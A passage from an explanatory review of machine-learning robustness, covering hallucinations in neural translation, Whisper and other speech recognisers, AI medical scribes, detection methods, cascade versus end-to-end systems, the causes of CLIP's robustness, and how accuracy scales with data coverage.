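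"The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation" traced hallucinations on unaltered input to bad training pairs. The effect of adding 21,000 mismatched pairs to 160,000 ordinary ones depended on the kind of mismatch. In one version, each of 21 English sentences appeared 1,000 times, always with a different German sentence. The resulting model translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as a football player's remark about a victory. In another version, each of 21 German sentences appeared with 1,000 different English ones, and the model's translation of the same test sentence kept repeating phrases about the US and "the past two decades". Text collected automatically from the web could easily contain both patterns.

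These experiments provoke hallucinations, so they can't show how often hallucinations occur in ordinary use. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) searched for them among 1.3 million clean German sentences of the kind its translation system had trained on. It defines a hallucination as a translation that is detached from the source, so a wrong name or a missing clause doesn't count. In one strongly detached example, a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel near the station.

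Guerreiro and colleagues used several detection methods to pick out suspicious translations and had professional translators label 3,415 of them. Only 294 (9%) were hallucinations, and 60% were correct. Because the sample consisted of suspicious cases, hallucinations would be rarer in ordinary use. Earlier research had reported rates of 0.2 to 2% on familiar kinds of text, and Guerreiro and colleagues expected their own system to be near the bottom of that range. Their system was a small Transformer for one language pair with plenty of training data, so their estimate may not apply to the language models that people now use for translation.

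### Whisper and speakers with aphasia

Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper service on recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it hard to find and produce words. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran the segments through Whisper twice in April and May 2023. They flagged segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the person had spoken, then checked those segments by hand.

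Whisper invented text for 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and the gap remained when the researchers compared people of similar age, education and background. Pauses seem to be part of the reason. On average, 41% of a recording from someone with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group, and hallucinations were more common when this share was higher.

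The researchers classified 38% of the invented passages as harmful. Some described violence, some added false names, relationships or illnesses, and some imitated a broadcaster or directed the reader to a website. One transcript included an invented remark by a speaker about taking "Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

The 1.4% probably understates how often Whisper hallucinated at the time, because the method missed any invented text that came out the same way twice. The figure is too high for the updated version, which in December 2023 still hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 segments.

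Koenecke and colleagues found no hallucinations when they ran the same 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. That comparison favours the rivals, because the segments were chosen for Whisper's failures on them. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) largely avoid this bias in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, where they test Whisper and the five rivals on 6,185 longer segments. They confirmed 56 hallucinations, all from Whisper, a rate of at least 0.9%. Of these, 53 came from speakers with aphasia. Adding seconds of silence and making other small edits produced more hallucinations. The transcripts date from October 2023, so the audit doesn't describe current services.

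### Newer recognisers

Tests on audio without speech give much higher rates, because any text counts as invented, and the results vary widely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of the clips in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), every OpenAI version of Whisper wrote words for all 4,421 clips in which a separate program had detected no speech. The rate evidently depends on the length and type of the clips, so a single figure for "silence" is of little use. A version of Whisper fine-tuned by others wrote words for only 8.5% of the same 4,421 clips.

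Speech recognisers built on newer language models also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings, and a FunASR model did so for 29.3%. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, but the researchers who built it also chose the recordings.

The best recent evidence on real speech comes from *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), which ran seven recognisers, four of them versions of Whisper, on company earnings calls and kept 3,611 clips on which the transcripts disagreed most. Two annotators listened to each clip and marked any words with no basis in the audio, and a third settled disagreements. Depending on the system, 21% to 44% of transcripts contained a hallucination or a loop. Because the clips were selected for difficulty, these figures don't measure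 how often errors occur in a typical call, but they show that the problem extends beyond Whisper.

Most of the hallucinations were short and repetitive. Ten phrases per system, such as "thank you" and "okay", made up 55% of them on average. But a language model classified more than a quarter of each system's hallucinations as severe because they contradicted or changed the original meaning.

*MECAT* (2025) shows several models' outputs for two clips without speech. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B reported the words "I'm gonna be a daddy" in one of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either. These examples illustrate the failure, but two clips are too few to rank the models.

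### Medical notes

AI scribes draft the note for a doctor's appointment by using speech recognition to transcribe the conversation and a language model to summarise it. Either stage can introduce an invented symptom. Mei and colleagues cite Associated Press reporting that Nabla, a tool built on Whisper, had transcribed over 7 million visits. This figure indicates how many patients could be affected, but not how many notes contain inventions.

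The audit *One note in three* (2026) reported errors in about a third of notes from three deployed AI scribes. It recorded 618 findings, and its checks included three blinded sessions with clinicians. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) found that over 80% of notes in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, were free from significant errors, though a small number contained errors that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. The two results may be compatible, because the pilot counted only significant errors.

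Neither figure is a hallucination rate, since a note can also be wrong because something is missing. Praxis EMR's *Ambient AI in Medicine* cites hallucinations in 11.5% of notes from real visits and accidental omissions in 18%, but these figures are second-hand and come from a software vendor's blog. Human notes contain errors too, but the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians' notes were consistently better than the AI scribes'. The study measured thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, not invented content.

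### Finding invented text

Comparing the output with a correct transcript or translation can reveal invented text, but people who need the machine usually don't have one. Automatic comparison is also unreliable. When Barański and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the correct transcripts, it found 63% of the hallucinations in their test, but only 30% of its flags were correct. Word error rate is a poor way to identify hallucinations too, since some occurred in transcripts with an error rate as low as 6.25%.

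Repeated decoding detects invented text by checking whether it changes from one run to the next, as when Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper twice. Running the model twice doubles the computing, misses inventions that stay the same, and leaves people to check the differences. Guerreiro and colleagues generated ten extra translations with small random changes to the network, which caught a good share of hallucinations. When they replaced 200 suspicious translations with the best of the ten alternatives, the share of correct ones rose from 33% to 85%, so most of these hallucinations came from chance in one run and not from a fixed defect.

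Model confidence costs nothing extra. It is the average logarithm of the probabilities that the decoder gave to the pieces it chose:

(1/L) · Σₖ log P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, x)

where L is the number of pieces, yₖ is the k-th piece and x is the input. Guerreiro and colleagues found that low confidence was the best warning sign that doesn't need a reference translation. It did about as well as COMET, an automatic quality measure that does need one. The version of COMET that works without a reference missed almost all fully detached hallucinations.

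Confidence scores are less useful for detecting text invented during silence. In the hypothetical example above, the probabilities for "Thank you for watching" were 0.4, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95. Their average logarithm is −0.28, which corresponds to about 75% per word, so averaging mostly hides the low probability of the first word. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that Whisper assigns high confidence to its transcripts of both speech and non-speech, even though signals inside its decoder clearly separate the two.

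Barański and colleagues trained a simple classifier on such internal signals. It caught 58.5% of Whisper large-v3's hallucinations on difficult speech, and 53.9% of the outputs it flagged were hallucinations. It needs labelled examples and access to the network, but little computation.

Using the decoder's attention to detect invented translations gives mixed results. Guerreiro and colleagues flagged translations for which the decoder attended mostly to the marker at the end of the source sentence, and almost all of them were correct. Researchers had long assumed that such translations were probably invented. Counting the source words that get hardly any attention worked much better, but mostly found cases that checking for low confidence had already caught. A search for repeated word sequences raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 looping translations.

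A recogniser can also run a speech detector first and skip the parts without speech. This takes little compute and should prevent many inventions, but Barański and colleagues note that earlier tests of such remedies used non-speech or artificially damaged audio. There seems to be no good figure for how many it prevents in ordinary recordings. A detector may also remove quiet speech, and it can't help when a sentence breaks off. Deleting common invented phrases can remove real speech too, because people do say "thank you". *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* finds that a list of such phrases works only once the clip is known to be blank.

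Human review can catch what these methods miss, if the reviewer has the recording or remembers the conversation. A doctor who has just seen the patient may notice an invented drug, but a colleague who reads the note a year later probably won't. Review also takes up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

### When the average improves but the hidden errors don't

Koenecke and colleagues contrast hallucinations with an error such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", which a reader can easily work out. Average error rates treat the two alike. Here is an invented comparison of two translation systems on 1,000 sentences:

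| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong in a way the reader notices | 180 | 20 |
| Wrong but plausible | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong sentences among those that look fine | 20 of 820 (2.4%) | 30 of 980 (3.1%) |

Total errors fall by 75% and noticeable ones by 89%. A reader who corrects nothing is much better off with the new system, and so is one who checks every sentence against the source, because there are only 50 errors to fix. But a reader who corrects only what looks wrong ends up with 30 errors instead of 20, and has less reason to suspect the remaining text. If the new system had made 10 plausible errors instead of 30, all three readers would be better off, so the number of plausible errors matters more than their share of all errors.

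### Old brittleness or a smaller problem

There is a good case that this is the old brittleness in another form. A long pause or an unfinished sentence, which a human listener handles easily, can make a speech recogniser invent a sentence. In the 2019 translation test, moving to unfamiliar text raised the hallucination rate from 2% to 35%. A system that translates a line about subtlety as a statement about kidney patients also fits McCarthy's complaint that expert systems don't recognise their own limitations. The harm falls more heavily on people with unusual speech, whom the older recognisers also served badly.

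Invented output varies too much between systems of the same general type to be unavoidable in deep learning. Hallucinations in real speech were rare even in 2023, at around 1% of segments, and developers have reduced them without abandoning neural networks. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting hallucinations on non-speech audio by over 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. The five rival services apparently didn't have the problem on the same interviews. In translation, training on more kinds of text removed much of the out-of-domain failure.

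The second argument is stronger for ordinary conversation and for translation between well-resourced languages, where the old systems made far more errors in total. The first still holds for recordings with long silences and for text unlike anything in the training data. A hospital or court that keeps only the transcript of such a recording could be worse off than it was with an older system that left gaps.

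## What produced the gain, joint training, broader data or scale

Several things changed at once when neural networks replaced the older systems. Whisper, for example, is a single network instead of a pipeline, but it also learned from far more varied recordings and used far more computing power. Its results alone can't show which of these changes mattered.

The three main explanations lead to different predictions. In end-to-end learning, later parts of a network can make up for errors in earlier ones. If this produced the gain, a single network should hold up better on unfamiliar input than a pipeline trained on the same data. If broader data produced it, changing the data should affect robustness whatever the method, and changing only the method should make little difference. If scale produced it, more examples and bigger networks should be enough to improve robustness, even when the extra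 examples add no variety.

### How errors compound in a pipeline

Suppose a pipeline has four stages, each handles 95% of its inputs correctly, and a mistake at any stage makes the final result wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the pipeline is right 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time. If unfamiliar recordings lower each stage to 85%, the pipeline is right only 0.85⁴ = 52% of the time. A 10-point drop at each stage therefore lowers the pipeline's accuracy by 29 points.

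Real pipelines can do better than this, because their stages often fail on the same difficult inputs. If all four stages fail on the same 5%, the pipeline still gets 95% right. But an early stage can limit the accuracy of the whole pipeline. Watson's search found the right answer for about 85% of questions, and no later scoring program could recover the others.

Information also gets lost between stages. Suppose a recogniser gives "sixteen" a probability of 0.55 and "sixty" 0.45 in a sentence about someone's retirement. If it passes on only its best guess, "sixty" is lost. If the next stage receives both words with their probabilities, it can also weigh them by context. If the context makes "sixty" 20 times likelier, that word scores 0.45 × 20 = 9 against 0.55 for "sixteen", and the stage outputs "sixty". Engineers knew this, and Microsoft's 2016 recogniser kept its 500 best transcripts for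 a later stage to rescore.

Joint training goes further, because it changes what the early part learns. Let h be what the first part of a network passes to the second, ŷ the final output, L the final error, and θ a weight in the first part. Training adjusts θ according to

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂ŷ · ∂ŷ/∂h · ∂h/∂θ

If the three factors are 0.1, 3 and 2, their product is 0.6. Because the product is positive, raising θ would increase the final error, so training lowers θ. The first part therefore learns most from the mistakes that affect the final output. In a pipeline, engineers instead train the first stage against its own target, such as a correct transcript, where confusing "sixteen" with "sixty" counts no more than getting "a" wrong.

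The second part of a jointly trained network also learns from the first part's actual output, including its errors. A separately built translation stage usually learns from clean text and then receives faulty transcripts, which is a distribution shift inside the system. Engineers can reduce this mismatch without joint training by adding faulty transcripts to the training data. Neither method by itself prepares the system for kinds of noise that are missing from its training data.

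### Speech recognisers trained on one domain or four

In *Toward Cross-Domain Speech Recognition with End-to-End Models* (2020), Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel varied the method and the data separately. They collected 318 hours of telephone calls, 453 of lectures, 363 of audiobooks and 148 of broadcast news. They trained both hybrid recognisers and end-to-end networks with no separate language model, first on each domain alone and then on all four together.

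Hybrid and end-to-end speech recognizers both failed badly when trained on one domain and tested on another. A hybrid trained on telephone calls had a word error rate of 23.3% on other calls and 65.7% on lectures. An end-to-end network that writes its output letter by letter, also trained on calls, had rates of 22.9% and 45.4%. When trained on audiobooks, the hybrid had an error rate of 61.6% on calls and the end-to-end network had 72.7%.

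The hybrid did better than the jointly trained recogniser in 10 of the study's 12 pairs of mismatched training and test domains. It had an advantage because the researchers gave it a language model suited to each test domain. Even so, joint training on narrow data didn't make the recogniser robust.

The next table compares training on the test's own domain with training on all four domains. An LSTM is a network that carries information from one frame of sound to the next, which the simpler feed-forward network doesn't.

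| Recogniser | Training data | Telephone | Lectures | Audiobooks | Broadcast news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, feed-forward | own domain | 23.3% | 12.0% | 6.5% | 14.5% |
| Hybrid, feed-forward | all four | 23.2% | 11.1% | 6.4% | 13.6% |
| Hybrid, LSTM | own domain | 18.3% | 10.5% | 5.9% | 12.8% |
| Hybrid, LSTM | all four | 18.3% | 9.6% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| End-to-end, letters | own domain | 22.9% | 13.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% |
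| End-to-end, letters | all four | 18.2% | 10.6% | 7.6% | 20.8% |

On telephone calls, the extra domains hardly changed the feed-forward hybrid's error rate but cut the end-to-end network's by 4.7 points. This difference does not clearly favour joint training, because the LSTM hybrid already had an error rate of 18.3% with telephone data alone. The LSTM hybrid is the fairer comparison, since the end-to-end network also uses LSTM layers. Broad data let the end-to-end network catch up with a specialist system on calls, but the LSTM hybrid stayed ahead on the other three test sets. The end-to-end network's high error rate on broadcast news comes from very long recordings, which the letter-by-letter version handled badly. A version that outputs whole words had an error rate of 11.9% there.

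The hybrid's lead depended on knowing the domain in advance. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the matched language models with one built from all four sets of transcripts, the LSTM hybrid's error rate rose to 19.2% on calls, 11.1% on lectures and 8.4% on audiobooks, all slightly worse than the end-to-end network's results. Joint training therefore has a practical advantage for a service that accepts any recording, because the right language model can't be chosen beforehand.

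These test sets all come from domains in the mixed training data, so they mainly measure coverage. One outside test used 3,000 utterances from Skype conversations. The LSTM hybrid trained on all four domains had an error rate of 24.2% with the most suitable language model and 25.2% with the mixed one. An end-to-end network had an error rate of 23.3% when set to treat the recordings as telephone calls. An advantage of one or two points on a single test set is weak evidence that joint training helps with unfamiliar sources.

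The mixed networks may work partly as four specialized networks in one, since a small classifier given 31 frames of sound could identify the collection they came from with 96.5% accuracy.

When data are scarce, joint training can produce much higher error rates than a hybrid system. In *A Comparison of Hybrid and End-to-End Models for Syllable Recognition*, Bayerl and Riedhammer (2019) trained hybrid and end-to-end recognisers on about 46 hours of German conversations about appointments and travel, and measured syllable errors rather than word errors. The hybrid had an error rate of 10.0%, compared with 29.8% for the best end-to-end network. The paper's abstract gives 27.5% for the end-to-end network, but that result is from a version with only the 199 most common syllables, on which the hybrid did worse, at 32.9%.

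The hybrid's success came from its language model, without which its error rate was 58.7%. Bayerl and Riedhammer built that model by counting four-syllable sequences in the same training transcripts, so the hybrid made better use of the same text. The end-to-end network was small and had no language model to correct its output, so a better design might have narrowed the gap. The study shows how much structure helps when data are scarce, but not how well either system handles speech unlike its training data, because the test speech came from the same collection.

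### Why CLIP was more robust

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness in object recognition: the number of training images, their source, the use of captions in training, the wording of category descriptions at test time, and the contrastive method, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

To test whether training on captions makes a network more robust, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained one network to match these photographs with their captions and another to predict the usual categories. For both networks, accuracy on standard test images had roughly the same relationship to accuracy on images that differed from the training data. Neither network was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

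They also did the reverse, removing most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset on which CLIP training does produce robust networks. They first trained a network on the images alone, teaching it to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture, then fine-tuned it on 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of an ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. CLIP training on the full dataset gave 37.9% and 19.9%, so captions and a language model added very little.

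The other possible causes didn't explain the gain either. In more than a hundred experiments with the wording, some of which put random words around the category name, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell. Contrastive training on ImageNet images gave little or no robustness. Earlier work by Taori, Miller and their colleagues had found that randomly removing training images lowers accuracy but leaves a model on the same line.

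Fang and colleagues conclude that a more diverse training distribution is the main cause of the gain. Their experiments support the slightly weaker claim that the source of the images matters and the training method has little effect, because they changed the source but never varied diversity by itself. They also measured robustness using ImageNet as the baseline test, which Shi and colleagues showed can make YFCC models look more robust than they are.

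The photographs-only experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues avoids both problems because it held the method and the number of images fixed. Adding renditions to the training data more than doubled accuracy on renditions, so broader data can help a great deal even without more images.

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), Feuer and colleagues provide further evidence that sheer size does not explain the gain. With 2.4 million training images, they came close to the robustness of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million.

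More sources don't always help, however. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared several collections of captioned web images and found that training on a mixture produced less robust models than training on the best collection alone. "Broader data" is therefore too vague an explanation if it only means data from more sources. The added data have to cover the kinds of input on which the system would otherwise fail, and adding other data can displace these useful examples.

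Scale still matters, because effective robustness excludes any improvement that comes from higher home accuracy. Enough data of the same kind could remove most failures by raising home accuracy, but some shifts are too large for this to work. The networks that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only on photographs stayed far behind on renditions at every dataset size.

### Separate and merged stages in speech translation

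Speech translation is a useful test of joint training because cascades and direct systems are both still in use. A cascade transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript. A direct system goes from the sound to the translated text. Many recent direct systems are speech language models, which are large language models with an audio encoder attached.

In *Hearing to Translate*, Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) compared 12 cascades, 6 speech language models and 4 direct systems without a large language model on 16 benchmarks and 13 language pairs. Cascades were the most reliable overall, and only two speech language models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, consistently came close to the best cascades or beat them. The 4 direct systems did worse than both other groups. In a small human evaluation with one system of each kind, the cascade averaged 81.7 out of 100, the speech language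 model 80.4 and the direct system 78.3.

The plain direct systems came last, which suggests that merging stages was not the main source of quality. They are limited by their training data, because joint training needs examples that run from the input to the final output, and recordings paired with translations are scarce. A cascade can train its recogniser on transcribed speech and its translator on ordinary text, and there is far more of both.

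The systems in the main comparison also contained different language models, so to isolate the effect of merging, Papi and colleagues compared Qwen3-Omni with four cascades that used a Qwen3 language model for translation. An automatic measure scored the translations from 0 to 100. Qwen3-Omni beat all the cascades on five of seven tests and lost to the best one by 0.6 and 0.5 points on the other two. Its largest lead over the best cascade was 1.4 points. Merging seems to help when the language model is held constant, but the differences were small, and Qwen3-Omni needed extra training that the cascades did not.

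Errors compounded most clearly in noise. Background chatter lowered every system's score by at least 38%, and five of the six speech language models held up at least as well as the cascades. The researchers inspected the output and found that the cascades' recognisers often invented text in noise. The language models translating that text had no access to the audio, so they passed on the errors or made them worse.

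Merging did not help with everything that a transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice. Most speech language models handled emotional speech less well than the cascades did, although they receive the sound itself. Two speech language models also lost more than 90% of their score on entire talks, while several cascades lost almost nothing.

A merged network can also behave much like the pipeline it replaced. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech language models with such pipelines, called cascades, on classifying spoken text and answering spoken questions. One model, Ultravox, made nearly the same mistakes as a cascade with the same language model. When both got the topic of a news item wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In one question, both turned "mountie" into "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and answered New York instead of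 Toronto. Billa also found words of the transcript inside the network's intermediate layers. The answers of another merged model, Qwen2-Audio, differed considerably more from those of its matching cascade.

Billa reports the opposite result for noise. With chatter as loud as the speech, a Whisper-based cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy, while the merged models lost 3.9 to 12.7 on two of the three tasks. Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal appear in both studies, so the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. A classifier can often identify a sentence's topic or sentiment when several words are wrong, but a translation has to get nearly all of them right. Billa attributes the cascade's robustness to Whisper's 680,000 hours of varied training audio, which again points to data rather than the number of stages as the cause.

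Results from 2026 are just as mixed. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) reports that a three-stage cascade scored 0.646 on one test set, compared with 0.838 for Qwen3-Omni, and attributes the gap to errors carried from stage to stage. But a two-stage cascade ranked first when the benchmark scored a transcript of the spoken output.

*NaijaS2ST* (2026) found that the best direct systems beat a cascade for several Nigerian languages, and *Ti-Audio* (2026) reports the same for Tibetan. This is plausible for languages with few transcribed recordings, where a cascade's recogniser is likely to be weak. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) uses a cascade for simultaneous translation between better-resourced languages, partly because cascades had performed best in the previous year's competition.

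### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues for general methods and computing power over human knowledge. His examples include speech recognition, where statistical methods displaced hand-written knowledge about words and sounds, and computer vision, where learned features displaced SIFT. He accepted that built-in knowledge helps at first, so the German syllable study doesn't contradict his argument. A count-based language model is valuable with 46 hours of speech but may be unnecessary with 680,000 hours.

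The success of cascades is also consistent with Sutton's lesson, which favours learning over hand-written knowledge but doesn't cover whether one network should do the whole job. The stages of a cascade are large networks that learned from data, without hand-written translation rules.

The evidence on CLIP is harder to fit into the lesson. More computing power lets a network learn from more examples, but it doesn't determine which ones. CLIP's developers collected captioned pictures from the web instead of labelling more photographs, and that choice made a large difference to what the network could handle.

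People also still design parts of the networks themselves. AlphaFold 2 was more accurate with its hand-designed triangle updates than without them. In his objection to Sutton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that people had built useful structure into image networks too. Sutton seems right about hand-written rules and hand-designed features, but more computing only partly explains why the brittleness decreased.

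### What joint training adds to broad data

Joint training by itself reduces the losses between stages, and engineers no longer have to choose a dictionary or language model for each domain. In the fairest comparisons, it improved results by a percentage point or two at most, and accuracy still collapsed on unfamiliar recordings.

Joint training helps more when the data are broad. Adding three other domains improved the end-to-end, letter-by-letter speech network by 2.4 to 4.7 points, while the LSTM hybrid gained at most 1.2. Part of that difference arose because the end-to-end network started with worse results, but it could also learn both how people speak and which words they use from the added recordings. Such a network can learn from almost any audio with a transcript, which makes it practical to train on data from the web.

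A single network doesn't have to do the whole task, though. In speech translation, cascades of separate models often match single-network systems when each stage has learned from broad data. The older pipelines were therefore brittle mainly because of what their stages had learned, and only partly because the stages were separate.

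## Properties the successful domains shared

If broad data explain much of the gain, it matters why these five domains had such data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009), a paper from Google, gave an early answer for two of them. It called speech recognition and translation the biggest successes of machine learning on language, even though both are much harder than sorting documents by topic. Organisations like the European Union translate documents every day, and broadcasters caption their programmes, so many inputs with matching outputs existed before any researcher asked for them. By contrast, few people need a sentence's grammatical structure written out, so researchers had to pay skilled annotators to produce examples, and the annotators were slow and often disagreed.

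Existing examples can't fully explain the success, because the statistical systems of 2009 had them too and were still brittle. The contrast with grammar has also weakened, since language models later learned a great deal of grammar from ordinary text. Halevy and colleagues partly anticipated this when they recommended learning from unlabelled data, which are far more plentiful than labelled data.

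### Later lists of conditions

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, gave eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. (This is the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, not the critic Melanie Mitchell.) The task should:

- turn well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs
- have large digital datasets of such pairs, or a way to create them
- give clear feedback, with definite goals and measures
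- need no long chains of reasoning that depend on common sense
- need no detailed explanation of each decision
- tolerate some errors
- change slowly
- need no special dexterity or mobility

The list was meant for supervised learning, then the dominant approach, which learns from labelled examples. How slowly a domain must change depends on how quickly new data arrives. Spam filters keep up with spammers partly because new emails arrive faster than spam changes.

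In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, reduces the conditions to one, verifiability. Unlike hand-written programs, which automate what people can specify, he argues that neural networks automate what people can verify. A network can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and have each one scored automatically. Karpathy uses this to explain why language models improve faster at mathematics and code than at creative or strategic work.

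Checkability in this sense fits the five domains only loosely. A predicted protein structure is right or wrong, but a laboratory may need years to find out, which is too slow to give a network feedback during training. A sentence has many acceptable translations, and training on automatic quality scores can raise the scores without satisfying human raters. Systems in both domains learned mostly from existing examples. A quick automatic check is perhaps better understood as a substitute for such examples. In Go and chess, as Brynjolfsson and Mitchell point out, a program can simulate the game perfectly and so generate millions of labelled examples.

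### Six properties and how to look for them

Leaving aside reasoning and dexterity, which matter more for planning and robotics, six properties are definite enough to look for:

- Naturally occurring labels: people already produce the inputs together with the right outputs, for reasons of their own. The test is how many pairs exist before anyone pays for annotation.
- Coverage of rare cases: the total size of the dataset is a poor guide, so one has to count the examples of each unusual kind of input.
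- A checkable answer: independent judges agree on whether an output is right. Their rate of agreement and the cost of a check are both measurable.
- One input and one output: each input has a single right answer, or a few similar ones, and the system's answer doesn't affect what input comes next.
- Slow change: a system trained on older data still works on new data. One can test this by splitting the data by date.
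- Tolerance of error: an occasional mistake costs little, or somebody will catch it.

| Domain | Natural labels | Coverage of rare cases | Checkable answer | One input, one output | Slow change | Tolerance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Yes, subtitles and transcripts | Good for adult English, poor for children | Mostly | Yes | Yes, except new names | High for captions, low for medical notes |
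| Translation | Yes, published translations | Good for large languages, poor for small ones | Partly, since raters disagree | Mostly | Yes, except slang | High for casual reading, low for contracts |
| Object recognition | Yes, web captions | Good for common things, poor for rare ones | Mostly | Yes | Yes | High for sorting photographs, low for inspection |
| Question answering | Partly, since text states facts but seldom as answers | Good for well-known facts, poor for obscure ones | Mostly, for short answers | Mostly, though searching takes several steps | No for news | High for trivia, low for medicine |
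| Protein structure | Yes, but only about 100,000 measured structures | Good for proteins with many relatives | Yes, but slowly | Mostly, though some proteins have two folds | Yes | High if a laboratory tests the result |

Most of these properties also held for the older systems, so they can't explain what changed. Phrase-based translation, for example, also turned one input into one output, in a task that changed slowly. The properties may describe where learning from examples can work at all. Tolerance of error depends on what people do with the output, and it makes a system easier to use but no less brittle. Coverage is the remaining possible explanation, and it varies a good deal within each domain.

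### How accuracy rises with the number of examples

Question answering provides the clearest evidence on coverage. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer (for example, Dante and Florence). BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights), answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and over 55% when about 10,000 did.

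People who had the background text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions from a training set, which removed about 30% of the set, and retrained a smaller model. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions that had previously had many relevant documents. The document counts are rough. Of 300 documents that the researchers checked by hand, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

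The relationship between accuracy and the number of documents n is roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

BLOOM's accuracy rose about 30 points over three tenfold increases in the number of documents about a fact, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. If the trend continued, going from 55% to 65% would take 90,000 more documents about the fact, and going from 65% to 75% would take another 900,000.

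Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found the same kind of relationship for images. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in both the picture and the caption of training examples, then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models (10 CLIP networks and 24 image generators). Each equal gain in performance required multiplying the number of examples. This was still true after they removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests, out of 200 million in the training set, and for networks trained entirely on synthetic pictures.

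The Let It Wag! test covers 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP networks tested scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Some of that gap may exist because the concepts are hard to identify, as a wormsnake would be for most people. The gap seemed smaller for larger networks.

Udandarao and colleagues conclude that results like CLIP's shouldn't be called "zero-shot". The term is still accurate in the narrow sense that the test datasets were unseen. But most of the concepts in those tests had appeared in CLIP's training data, so its scores are weaker evidence of how it performs on concepts that hadn't.

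The logarithmic relationship also casts doubt on Halevy and colleagues' suggestion that, for many tasks, a billion or so examples amount to a closed set of everything people care about. The most common items are covered early, but the rest may not be, because web data are long-tailed, with a few very common kinds of item and an enormous number of rare ones. Over two-thirds of the concepts in the image study were almost absent from the training data. Collecting more of the web helps less than one might expect, because separate collections tend to have few examples of the same things. In the question-answering study, the number of documents for each question had a rank correlation of at least 0.87 between any two text collections.

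### Newer tests on facts

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put model size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were, from 0 to 1:

quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation among 16 models of known size. In a linear version of the formula, ten times as many works on a topic raised quality by about 0.08, and making a Llama model ten times larger raised it by about 0.22. Making the model ten times larger therefore raised quality as much as having roughly 600 times as many works (10 to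 the power 0.22/0.08). The narrowest topics had fewer than 50 works in total, though, and listing ten of those would be harder for anyone.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models lack rare facts or have stored them but can't retrieve them. It tested storage by giving a model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and having it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. It tested recall by asking four questions without that text, covering two wordings and both directions of the fact, and the model had to get all four right.

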